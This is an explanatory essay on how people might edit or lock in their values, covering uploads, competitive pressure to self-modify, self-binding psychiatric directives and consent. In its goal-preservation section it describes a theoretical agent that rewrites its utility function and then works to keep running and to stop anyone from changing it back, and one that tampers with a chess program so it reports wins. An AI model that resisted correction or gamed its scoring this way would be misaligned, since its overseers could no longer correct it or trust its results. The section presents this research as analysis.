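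Exact editing could make a value last much longer, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If a man has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing his faith, he has about a 13 per cent chance of still having it after a century. If an edit cuts the yearly chance to one in 100,000, he has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping his faith for 10,000 years.

Until now, death has limited how long any one person could keep their influence. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. Rulers might not need to be immortal, though, if they could choose the values of the next generation. A government that starts with only temporary control might use ten secure years to arrange another twenty, and those twenty to arrange forty. MacAskill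 calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. That guess depends on his view that artificial general intelligence is reasonably likely in our lifetimes and would lead to very rapid technological progress. The definition of lock-in doesn't depend on that view, and it also applies to one upload's future opinions, though fixing those would matter much less to everyone else.

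### Why an agent would keep its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any intelligent system would have a reason to protect its goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. For example, a woman who wants to save a forest has reason to refuse a pill that would make her prefer car parks, because after taking it she would stop protecting the trees.

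Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent does something in the world at each step and can also choose the utility function it will use at the next step. It values a series of results as

*V* = *s*₁ + *γs*₂ + *γ*²*s*₃ + …

Here each *s* is a score between 0 and 1, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. If *γ* is 0.9 and the score is always *s*, the total is 10*s*, so the best possible total is 10.

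Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a higher score for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it switch to a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1. To use invented numbers, suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games if it keeps trying, and scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If it switches, it will stop caring how it plays and win only 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues describe three kinds of agent, which would value the options differently:

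| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | How it expects to play after switching | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | As well as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Carelessly | 6 | 1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent changes its values because it will then give even a defeat the top score. Afterwards it may care only about continuing to run and preventing anyone from changing its values back. The ignorant agent overlooks how the change would affect its own play, so it has no reason to make the change or refuse it. If it happens to make the change, its total falls from 6 to 1 by its original standard.

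The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly and judges those games by what it wants now, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent always chooses the best available option, any changes it makes to itself will be harmless by its original standard. For instance, it might rewrite its code to run faster. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win after every game.

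So Omohundro's argument holds only for an agent that both foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. The theorem doesn't show that an agent ought to judge them that way. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, and they acknowledge that this makes the realistic agent's good performance nearly tautological. The hedonistic agent gets a perfect score if it is judged by the utility function it ends up with. A person deciding whether to enter the desire machine needs to know which of these standards should count, but the theorem assumes the original one.

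### When small mistakes grow

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when it is slightly imperfect. Suppose each option it picks may be worse than the best one by up to *ε*. An agent that can't change itself would never do worse than that. If it can change itself, then by step *t* it may be losing as much as the smaller of

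*ε* / *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − *γ*)

The second amount is everything it could have gained. With *γ* at 0.9 and *ε* at only 0.1, the possible loss rises to about 1 by the 23rd step and reaches the maximum of 10 by the 45th.

This can happen because the agent gives less weight to later results. A loss of 10 that is 44 steps away counts as slightly less than 0.1 now, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 may accept a change that will eventually ruin everything it cares about. The less weight it gives later results, the sooner this can happen. If *γ* is 0.5, it could lose everything by the sixth step.

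Other imperfections don't grow in this way. An agent might have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly inaccurate beliefs, or give the future slightly too little weight. As long as it always chooses the best option by its own standards, it won't make changes that look worse to it, and the possible loss stays the same over time. Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly or this fast. But people often choose carelessly and care more about this week than next year, so an upload who made many small edits to herself would have reason to worry about both habits.

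### Why people fit the theory badly

Unlike people, the agents in these models have complete utility functions and know exactly what each change would do. Giang, the serious man who would like to value frivolity a little more, hasn't decided how much more, and he may have no hidden utility function that determines the amount.

He also wants to become less serious partly because he thinks it would be a better way to be. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's utility function depends only on what the agent does and observes in the world, not on changes to the agent itself. Someone who wants to be kinder only to bring about more kind acts might fit that assumption, but someone who also wants to be kinder for its own sake doesn't, because she values the change itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many second-order preferences, including most of those people give as reasons for trying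 to improve their characters.

Another difficulty is that a realistic agent will want to stop learning if learning more about what is valuable changes its utility function, because it judges the future by the function it has now. A fifteen-year-old who reasoned like this would try to keep the same values until she was fifty. Pettigrew's Effie would avoid the problem because she treats her values as an estimate of what is truly worth wanting, so her aim would stay the same as the estimate improved.

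The realistic agent is a better model for someone who only wants to remove an obstacle. A smoker who has wanted to quit for twenty years could delete his craving and leave his other desires alone. He would judge the edit by values he already has, and he would still have them afterwards if it worked as he expected.

Some people might try to make permanent only the way they revise their values. MacAskill allows that a person's values can include a recipe for how they should change over time. A woman could leave her political opinions open and make permanent only her willingness to follow the best argument. But she would still have to specify what makes one argument better than another, and she might otherwise have improved her present idea of that.

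She can also leave many questions unanswered in ordinary life. She may never have decided how much more her children matter to her than strangers do, and she can work it out when a case comes up. To fix her values permanently and exactly, she would have to choose a figure in advance, even if she could only guess.

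## Could people refuse if others were changing themselves?

Someone who dislikes the idea of changing her values can simply decline, as long as declining costs her little. It may cost her a lot if her rivals accept. Suppose Maya and Tom are lawyers at a firm that will soon make one of them a partner. A safe treatment would make either of them love legal work and lose interest in most other things, including their friends. Both of them want the partnership, but they also care about their friends and would like to go on caring. Scored by the values they hold now, with Maya's score first, their choices look like this:

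| | Tom refuses | Tom takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Maya takes it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Tom refuses, Maya scores 4 by taking the treatment and 3 by refusing. If Tom takes it, she scores 2 by taking it and 1 by refusing. She does better by taking it whatever he does, and he is in the same position. So they both take it and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

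People in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma usually complain about it. Two shopkeepers who each open on Sundays only because the other does will miss their Sundays off, and may both support a law that closes shops on Sundays. But the treatment has changed what Maya and Tom want. Each may now rate the result at 4 and think an evening in a pub is a waste of time. They have lost something only by their old values, which neither still holds, so neither will campaign to get it back.

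Under Pettigrew's weighted average, this might not be a loss either. If the old and new scores are on the same scale and Maya gives her present and later selves equal weight, the result is worth (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, the same as if they had both refused.

### Advantages that cancel out

Whether competition does harm depends on where the benefit of a change comes from. Let *b* be what the treatment gives Maya even if everyone takes it, *c* what it costs her by her present values, and *p* the advantage it gives her over someone who hasn't taken it. If she takes it alone, she gains *b* + *p* − *c*. If Tom takes it too, their advantages cancel out and each is left with *b* − *c*. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when

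*b* < *c* < *b* + *p*

In the table, *p* is 2 and *c* is 1 more than *b*.

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things that are valuable to have because others don't have them. He remarked that if everyone stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* gives the example of cosmetic surgery, which may leave a group of friends no better off if they all have it. Reading is different, because it becomes more useful when other people can read too. Many changes benefit people in both ways. A cleverer lawyer takes clients from her rivals, but she may also write contracts that cause fewer disputes.

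If *b* is greater than *c*, competition does no harm, because everyone ends up better off by the values they started with. Competition also does no harm if *p* is very small. For example, if Tom takes a pill that makes him love opera, Maya can go on disliking opera without hurting her career.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) describes a worse kind of race. If enhancements keep improving, each generation will lose out to the next, and people might be obsolete by their early twenties. Sparrow thinks it could be rational to prefer a ban on enhancements whose positional disadvantages outweigh their other benefits. He makes clear that this depends on how fast the technology improves and whether people can update the enhancements they already have. Updating could keep Maya from falling behind, but she would have to change her values again each time a better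 treatment came out.

### Minds that only work

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* extends the worry to whole populations. He argues that people enjoy things like humour, music and play because these helped our ancestors survive or impress one another, and that they may not always be useful in this way. Minds that could check each other's abilities directly might not need to show off with jokes. Competition could then favour minds that do nothing but work, or minds that hand over one task after another to specialised programs until nobody is left who experiences anything.

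A small difference in growth would be enough for one group to far outnumber another. Suppose two groups of uploads start equal in number. The first uses all its resources to make new copies and doubles every year. The second uses some of its resources for music and friends, and grows by 80 per cent a year. After 20 years the second group makes up about 11 per cent of the total, and after 50 years about half a per cent. It would still be trillions of times larger than at the start, so being outnumbered would hurt its members only if both groups needed the same limited resource, such as electricity.

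The economist Robin Hanson described how this might happen ten years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She will agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow money for its hardware and repay it from its wages. As long as wages are above the lowest amount she would accept, making another copy pays. Wages therefore fall to that amount, many other contract lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her.

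In Hanson's scenario, nobody has to change their own values. Uploads who will work for the lowest wages become the most numerous, and investors speed this up by lending to capable people with the most extreme or pliable values. Hanson expects successful uploads to give up luxuries that don't make them more productive, and to regard the loss of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. An upload who refused to copy herself could keep her values, but she would have hardly any influence on what most uploads cared about.

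Hanson doesn't think this would be a disaster. Total wealth would grow so fast that people who owned shares or property could stop working and keep getting richer. The uploads, which he calls ems, would be poor but would mostly value their lives. In his later book *The Age of Em*, he writes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He advises readers who dislike this future to look at it from the ems' point of view and consider what ems would say against our values.

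But if employers copy only people who enjoy working eighteen hours a day, we would expect the copies to like their lives. Their enthusiasm mostly reflects how employers chose them. In its review of the book, the Future of Life Institute accepts that people would probably come to approve of such a world, much as most people today prefer their lives to those of the 1930s, but asks whether that means we want it or are just following a path we can't leave.

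The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a stronger objection in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He admits that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but he wants to defend them anyway. He also thinks employers would do more than choose suitable people. They could control uploads' feelings of reward directly, or give them something like a stimulant that acted on only one part of the brain and increase the dose if they started thinking about philosophy at work.

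In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that workers are more productive when they take breaks, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. He adds that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, including Alexander. His reply gives good reason to doubt that employers would quickly reduce workers' minds to a single task. But employers would have reason to keep breaks and love only as long as they are profitable, and Hanson says he isn't offering any long-term assurances.

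The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson is too optimistic about who would be copied. If employers can choose from all of humanity, Caplan expects them to pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of Hanson's predictions about ems' social lives wrong.

### Athletes, students and soldiers

Doping puts athletes under the same pressure to keep up, though steroids mainly change muscles rather than values, and sporting authorities have tried for decades to stop it. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and their colleagues asked competitors whether they had doped in the past year. Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday, and the date determined whether they answered that question or a harmless one. A "yes" therefore didn't reveal that an athlete had doped, but the researchers could estimate from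 the total that about 44 per cent had. Drug tests at the championships caught about half a per cent. Careless answers could have distorted the survey, but only a large number of them would explain that gap.

Testing has probably still limited the doses of drugs athletes take. The women's world records in the shot put and discus date from 1987 and 1988, before surprise tests between competitions became common, and nobody had broken either by 2025. The end of state doping programmes in Eastern Europe must partly explain why the records have lasted. But if the risk of a test makes cheats take smaller doses, an athlete who refuses drugs has a better chance against them.

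In May 2026 the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas dropped the usual ban on doping. According to DW, competitors could take any substance the FDA had approved. Bangor University (2026) reports that the founder, Aron D'Souza, presented this as a matter of individual freedom and promised that the event would break world records. McDonald's *Sport or circus?* reports 42 athletes and more than six million in prize money. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, beating the official world record and winning a $1 million bonus (Muller, *Enhanced Games*, 2026). His was the only world record of the night, and the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reports that three "clean" athletes won their events.

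Refusing drugs didn't stop people from winning, even against rivals who could take them openly. This doesn't show that the drugs had no effect, because the athletes differed in talent and age. A fair test would compare the same people with and without drugs. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) also reports only that the winners said they were drug-free. McDonald notes that the organisers' website lists products before athletes, so the company may gain if ordinary people believe they need such drugs to keep up.

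Students and office workers feel some pressure too, though less. In an informal poll by the journal *Nature* in 2008, about one in five of 1,400 readers said they had taken drugs such as Ritalin or modafinil to improve their concentration or memory without a medical need. A third said they would feel pressure to give such drugs to their children if other children at school were taking them, which is the problem Maya faces. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll can't show how common this use is.

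The drugs may not give much of an advantage. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers one of three stimulants or a placebo, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. People on the drugs worked harder but chose worse sets. A student whose classmates work all night on pills may still feel she has to join them.

Soldiers often have even less freedom to refuse. The US Air Force gave pilots dextroamphetamine for long missions. Its consent form said taking the drug was voluntary, but also that a commander could judge a pilot who declined unfit to fly the mission. The practice attracted attention after an American pilot mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan in 2002, killing four. Defence lawyers cited the drug, while the Air Force blamed the pilots.

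Countries also compete with one another. In a joint report in 2021, British and German defence planners suggested that national interest, rather than any ethical argument, might in the end decide whether armed forces augment their soldiers. In 2020, France's military ethics committee accepted research on augmented soldiers but ruled out changes that would impair their free will or stop them from returning to civilian life, though rival armies don't have to follow those limits.

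### Keeping up with machines

Some people say AI is the competitor to worry about. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has argued since 2017 that people will need a much faster connection to computers to avoid being left behind. People type and speak far more slowly than computers exchange data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging with machines was probably our best-case scenario. Both men lead companies that build AI, so they have more power than most people to slow the race they describe.

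The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that a faster connection would help much. They estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If that is right, a telephone can already carry information as fast as Musk's brain could use it, and a faster connection would make little difference. An implant can still transform the life of someone who is paralysed, but that benefit doesn't depend on outperforming other people.

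A person who wanted to match the speed of a machine would have to change how she thinks. She might replace one part of her mind after another with something faster, as in Bostrom's scenario, and the resulting mind might not care about what she had wanted to protect. An employer who cared only about speed would also have little reason to keep her involved.

### What would make refusal possible

A ban would change Maya's choice by adding a penalty. She gains 1 by taking the treatment whatever Tom does, so the expected penalty has to exceed 1. If the authorities catch one offender in 50, the penalty itself has to exceed 50. They might also struggle to catch anyone, because a blood test can't show whether a lawyer loves her work because of a treatment, the way it can detect a steroid.

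She could also go abroad for the treatment. Hanson argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads despite a ban elsewhere. Computers would get cheaper during the delay, so the change would be more sudden and the first uploads would have a bigger lead over everyone else. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, though Hanson gives little weight to what people might do with the extra time. Bostrom thought control might require a "singleton", a single body able to make and enforce decisions for the whole world. Such a body could stop the race, but it could also lock in its own values.

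Licensing would allow treatments that are good for people even when everyone has them, and exclude those that mainly help one person beat another. The regulator would have to tell the two kinds apart and control the supply. Controlling supply is difficult even with stimulants, which students get from friends with prescriptions. The regulator would also have to keep judging treatments by the values of people who haven't had them, which would become harder if most of its members had been treated.

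Maya and Tom could agree that neither will take the treatment. They would need some way to check, and a reason to care about each other's trust after the firm has chosen its partner. Colleagues could help by disapproving of anyone who broke the agreement, although the communities in MacAskill's examples use the same kind of pressure to make people lock in their beliefs. The agreement would also be hard to restore once broken. Two shops in a price war can both raise their prices again, but if Tom takes the treatment, he will no longer want what the agreement was protecting.

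Hanson prefers taxes to bans. Suppose that if only one of the two lawyers takes the treatment, that lawyer must pay the other compensation worth *t* to each of them. Maya then scores 4 − *t* if she alone takes it, and 1 + *t* if she alone refuses. If *t* is more than 1, refusing is better for her whatever Tom does, even without a ban. This works only if money can make up for what the loser wanted, and if someone can still collect it once most people have changed. Hanson also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise because they could provoke a revolt.

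Caplan doubts that people who refused would keep their property for long. In Hanson's scenario, ems experience thousands of years in one ordinary year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, Caplan puts the chance at around 40 per cent a year, which is what 100 generations would give. Hanson replies that ems would depend on the same courts and banks as humans, so they would be reluctant to undermine them by robbing anyone.

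Some communities have managed to refuse together what their neighbours adopted. Roughly 400,000 Amish people in North America don't own cars and mostly live without mains electricity. They run their own schools, help to pay each other's medical bills, and sell food and furniture to their neighbours. American law makes this easier by exempting many of them from Social Security taxes and letting their children leave school after the eighth grade. Falling behind their neighbours in most kinds of competition does them little harm, because they don't want what the winners get. But they do need farmland, and as it gets more expensive, many of them have had to find other work.

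## Which changes leave a person able to reconsider?

Someone who changes her values, whether freely or to keep up with rivals, may have made a mistake. Her later approval of the change can't show that it was right, because the change may have caused that approval. But a mistake does much less harm if she can still discover it and change back.

### What reconsidering requires

A person needs five things to weigh a change against her former values and act on her conclusion. She needs a technical means of reversing the change, a memory and understanding of what she used to care about, judgement that responds to evidence and argument, and some motive to look again. She also needs other people not to prevent her from changing back or punish her for it. These conditions are a synthesis of several accounts of autonomy, not an established theory. They are worth separating because each can fail while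 the other four hold.

Suppose a surgeon destroys the brain tissue on which a man's love of painting depended. The man still remembers what painting meant to him, reasons as well as before and misses it badly. His family is eager to help, but the tissue won't grow back.

A woman who runs as software could have an easy way to undo changes to her values and still not know what to restore. She has deleted her love of music and every memory of it, and she is restless and willing to restore whatever she has lost. She can read in her file that she used to love music, but this means no more to her than reading that she used to love stamps.

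MacAskill's religious zealot made himself completely certain of his faith, so no evidence could lower his confidence and checking his beliefs would be pointless. That would be true even if he remembered his old doubts clearly, had a saved copy of his earlier mind, kept wanting to check and had friends who would welcome a change.

Another man still has his old diaries, and a nearby clinic could reverse his treatment in an hour. He reasons well and nobody controls him. But the treatment made him content, so he never reads the diaries. A woman in a commune may have the opposite problem. She wants to leave and knows exactly why, but the commune's leaders would keep her children from her if she left.

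A person needs all five conditions to be able to reconsider, so a change that would probably preserve each one may still leave the person unable to. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a change, all five would survive only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### How a value came about

Philosophers of autonomy have mostly asked whether a value is a person's own, not whether she can reconsider it. Many answer that a value is her own if she endorses it on reflection, but a brainwashed person would do that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that asking whether she endorses her endorsement only repeats the problem at a higher level.

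John Christman therefore looked at how a desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her self-reflection must not have been inhibited, and it must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

*Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) discusses a later test of this kind by Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman. In their example, Jane has devoted her life to relieving poverty. During an operation, a surgeon secretly gives her miserly desires and a wish to keep them. Sharp and Wasserman ask whether Jane would feel alienated from her miserliness if she learned where it came from and thought hard about it. If she would, they say she isn't fully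 responsible for acting on it. If the surgeon has made her unable to reject it whatever she learns, they say she can no longer reflect competently.

In De Marco's counterexample, a surgeon makes a woman called Sadie miserly and weakens her dislike of how she became so. She still has some of that dislike and can reject her miserliness, but the dislike is now too weak to make her do it. Sadie passes the test, yet it seems wrong to hold her fully responsible. De Marco thinks the surgeon wronged her by bypassing her capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as the capacity to assess and revise her values.

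*The Mystery of Mental Integrity* illustrates bypassing with the belief that the Earth is flat. If somebody argues for it, a listener can check the claim against her other beliefs. She can still do so if a device delivers the words by stimulating her auditory cortex. If the device produces the belief directly, she gets no chance to check it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that this kind of account also covers changes caused by natural forces, so bypassing doesn't require a manipulator.

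How someone came to hold a value doesn't determine whether they can reconsider it now. A monk might reach his faith through years of study and then modify himself so that he could never doubt it. A patient whose brain stimulator gives him a taste for Johnny Cash hasn't reasoned his way to it, but his doctor can switch off the current and let him think it over.

A series of posts by the researcher Nora Ammann on the "value change problem" connects the two questions. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that people really do change their values, by replacing, adding or refining them. Elsewhere in the series, she distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones by how they come about, whatever the new values are. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it, and the more she can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

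Clinics and recruiters could follow this standard without judging anyone's new values. But being able to stop during a change doesn't guarantee being able to go back afterward. The zealot, for example, directed his own change from start to finish, and nobody deceived him. Some worthwhile changes, such as having a child, also offer little chance to stop partway.

The kind of change affects how well a person will understand her old values. In one of Ammann's examples, Clara at first thinks honesty means not saying false things, then comes to think it also rules out deceiving people with true statements. She can still understand her earlier, simpler idea. If she had replaced honesty with a love of cunning, she might remember her old honesty only as naivety.

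### Six changes compared

The entries below are judgements about typical cases, and several of them are open to dispute.

| Change | Technical way back | Memory and understanding | Responsive judgement | Motive to look again | Freedom from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | Partly | Yes | Weak during the session, usually sound later | Usually | Usually |
| Lobotomy | No | Memory often, understanding doubtful | Often impaired | Often lost | Often absent in institutions |
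| Adjustable stimulation | Mostly | Usually | Usually, but not in mania | Depends on the settings | Depends on the doctor |
| Conversion | Usually | Usually | Usually | Varies | Depends on the group |
| Hedonic redesign | Depends on the method | May fade | Possibly | At risk | Unknown |
| Exact editing | Easy with a saved copy | Depends on the edit | Depends on the edit | Depends on the edit | Depends on who runs the computer |

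Psilocybin is rated "partly" for a way back because no treatment reverses a lasting change in belief. Someone who came away convinced that the universe is conscious can still read, argue and change her mind, as people do about beliefs they acquired in other ways. Converts can do the same, as the high turnover in the Unification Church suggests. But a convert who has given away her savings and lost touch with her family can't recover everything by leaving.

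A lobotomy patient might remember that he used to worry about his daughter's future. If the worry no longer has any force for him, he probably doesn't understand what he has lost. That is why lobotomy leaves a person so poorly able to reconsider, even if we ignore the destroyed tissue.

With a stimulator, the main obstacle to reconsidering is that a patient who wants it turned off may have to persuade a doctor who thinks the treatment is going well. The dispute over hedonic redesign is about whether Pearce's "gradients of bliss" would still give a person a motive to review her life.

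Exact editing could give the best or the worst results in the table. An upload could keep a saved copy of herself, all her memories and a regular reminder to review the change, but she could also remove any of these in an afternoon.

Freedom from others is hard to judge when someone has chosen to live under their authority. Some philosophers deny that such a person is autonomous, however freely she chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this view counts people as autonomous only if their way of life fits a particular outlook. To judge whether she can reconsider, we only need to know whether she could leave. A nun who has vowed obedience can leave if the convent lets her go and doesn't make her former friends shun her.

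### Safeguards and how they fail

A person who expects to lose some of these abilities can try to replace them in advance. One approach is to make only small changes. A reader commenting on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post about making people far more intelligent, recommends adding or replacing small parts of a mind one at a time, which helps to show which part caused a problem. But a series of steps that each look right can still lead to a result she would have refused at the start, so she needs to compare each step with where she began.

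A trial period with an automatic return would help someone who might never think to reconsider. Suppose 100 people take a treatment that makes them more content, and 30 of them would reverse it if they thought about it carefully. If only one in ten thinks about it carefully without prompting, about 3 of those 30 will reverse it. If the clinic returns everyone to their old values after a year and asks them to choose again, all 100 have to decide. They will also remember what the year was like, which Paul's chooser can't know in advance.

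A year may be too short to reveal slow losses, such as friends who gradually stop calling. The treatment might also leave her craving it, as a drug can, so even after it was reversed she wouldn't be choosing with quite her old mind. And when the year ends, she may refuse to reverse it.

An upload could leave an unmodified copy of herself in charge. The same reader suggests that this copy could examine the changed version and roll back the change, which might mean ending the changed version. This works better if the changed version is honest about what she is like, but she may not be if she knows that honesty could end her. The copy also knows no more about the new life than a human knows about being a vampire. The reader also thinks that some version should be able to amend the rules, because otherwise they will become a broken formality, although that version could then abolish them too.

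Most people would have to rely on a friend or relative instead, who may, like Kelly's husband Larry, simply miss the old self.

Someone planning to change her values could write a letter explaining her reasons and seal it until after the change. If her new self finds those reasons childish, the letter will do little to help her reconsider. It might work better if it gave her something to check. "If you haven't spoken to your sister for six months, ask her why" would still mean something to her after her values had changed.

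### Asking to be overruled

Some people with severe mental illness make self-binding directives, in which they agree in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse when they are ill. Doctors also call these Ulysses contracts, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and to ignore any order to untie him.

Advance directives suit bipolar disorder because episodes come and go. During mania, a woman may spend her savings and insist that she has never felt better. By the time she is ill enough for doctors to treat her against her will, the money may be gone. A directive lets her describe her early warning signs and the harms she most wants to avoid.

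Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared three legal systems. Only the Netherlands had specific rules for these directives. There, an independent doctor had to confirm that the patient could make the decision, and the directive had to state when treatment should begin, what it should involve, how long it could last and when it had to stop. German law didn't allow patients to order their own involuntary treatment. In England and Wales, patients could use a directive to ask for an assessment, but two doctors and a specialist social worker still had to agree to the admission.

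The Dutch rules on self-binding directives date from 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a Dutch interview study, found that very few people have completed a directive and that compulsory care is rarely based on one. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which is a long time in a manic episode. Scholten and colleagues also found worries that relatives would pressure patients, that nobody would be able to find the directive in a crisis, and that its instructions would no longer match what the patient wants when well. Patients and professionals raised few of the philosophers' doubts about whether a past self may bind a present one.

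In a survey of the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list, 77 per cent of 932 people with bipolar disorder thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 in favour, 89 per cent said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 against, 40 per cent said their thinking when unwell was valid. Support among patients in general could well be lower, because fewer than 6 per cent of people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire and the question began by saying that some people thought such statements were a good idea.

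Another analysis of the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that people who had experienced compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding, as were people who trusted mental health services. The first finding is reassuring, because those people knew what they would be agreeing to. The second suggests that a patient's willingness depends on who will enforce the agreement.

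### Can consent be irrevocable?

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that nobody can give up the right to withdraw consent to serious interference with their body. In her main example, taken from a video that went viral in 2013, Jessica was about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Earlier that day she had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. On the edge, she repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because her refusal had revoked her consent.

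One of her arguments is about information. A woman can try on a dress and know everything about it, but she isn't well placed to promise to wear it, unaltered, in a year, because her body or taste may have changed by then. Likewise, Jessica could have watched dozens of videos without learning how frightened she would be.

Sun's other argument applies even when fear has clouded someone's judgement. She thinks consent protects our bodily integrity as well as our autonomy. A person experiences the world through her body, and a terrified person experiences a threat to it whether or not she is thinking clearly. Sun therefore disagrees with the philosopher Tom Dougherty about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may continue, because pain and fear have distorted the patient's wishes. Sun thinks pain and fear are good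 reasons to withdraw consent, and that people tend to underestimate how bad both will be when they are calm.

The argument about information is weaker against self-binding directives. A woman who has been through four manic episodes knows what she is like in them and, if she has been treated involuntarily, what that is like. The argument about bodily integrity still applies. Sun accepts that doctors should sometimes hospitalise a person who has become dangerous to herself, even against her will. But she thinks they infringe a real claim when they do, and that the guilt they often feel is appropriate.

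These directives also don't permanently remove the patient's ability to reconsider. When the episode ends, she can think clearly again and revoke the directive. If treatment shortens the episode, she regains that ability sooner. An instruction to reverse a lasting change of values would be different, because the new self would never come to agree with it and might be fully competent throughout.

Sun's conclusion rules out telling a clinic to repeat a treatment every year, whatever the patient says at the time. It doesn't rule out a single irreversible operation, because a patient who doesn't change her mind beforehand has nothing left to refuse afterward. It would be odd if this made the permanent operation the safer choice. Sun objects that Jessica tried to silence her future self's attempts to protect herself, and an operation that removed the wish to protest would do that more thoroughly.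 Sun doesn't extend her argument to such operations, but someone planning one has reason to.

### Bringing back the old self

Suppose Jane's friends discover what the surgeon did, and another surgeon can make her generous again. Jane understands the offer and turns it down. If her friends force her to have the operation, they will rescue the woman who devoted her life to the poor, but they will also change the present Jane's values without her consent, as the first surgeon did to the earlier Jane.

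In a case Sun discusses, Dougherty imagines Subtle Sirens, whose song calmly and permanently makes sailors want to spend their lives listening to it, without driving them mad. He thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus if the ordinary Sirens have him raving, but must untie him if the Subtle Sirens have changed him and he is rational. Sun reaches a similar conclusion about dementia without relying on rationality. She thinks it would be wrong to let a woman with dementia die if the woman now wants life-saving treatment, even if she once signed a directive refusing it.

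Forced restoration is easiest to defend when the person has lost her competence and would probably be glad to regain it, and much harder once she has lived for years as someone new. By then, Jane might have married a man who admires her thrift. If she were an upload, restoring the old file might erase her memories of everyone she had come to love since.

If the surgeon also took away Jane's capacity to reject her miserliness, her friends have a less drastic option. They could restore only that capacity, tell her what happened and let her decide. She might refuse this too, and forcing it on her would still override her wishes. But she would lose far less, since she could still keep her miserliness after examining it.

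### Reasons to make a change permanent

Being able to reconsider has drawbacks. A promise is useful because other people can rely on it even after the person who made it no longer wants to keep it. In the fuller version of Parfit's story that Sun retells, the young Russian socialist signs a document that will give his inheritance to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, and Sun says she may then feel committed to two different men.

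Whatever his wife should do, the young man chose a fairly good way to protect his ideals, because he restricted what he could later do with his money without altering his own mind. In middle age he can still remember why he signed, argue that he was foolish and campaign for the rights of landowners. If he had instead made himself unable to stop being a socialist, the peasants would have been no safer, and he could never have discovered that any of his other socialist beliefs were wrong.

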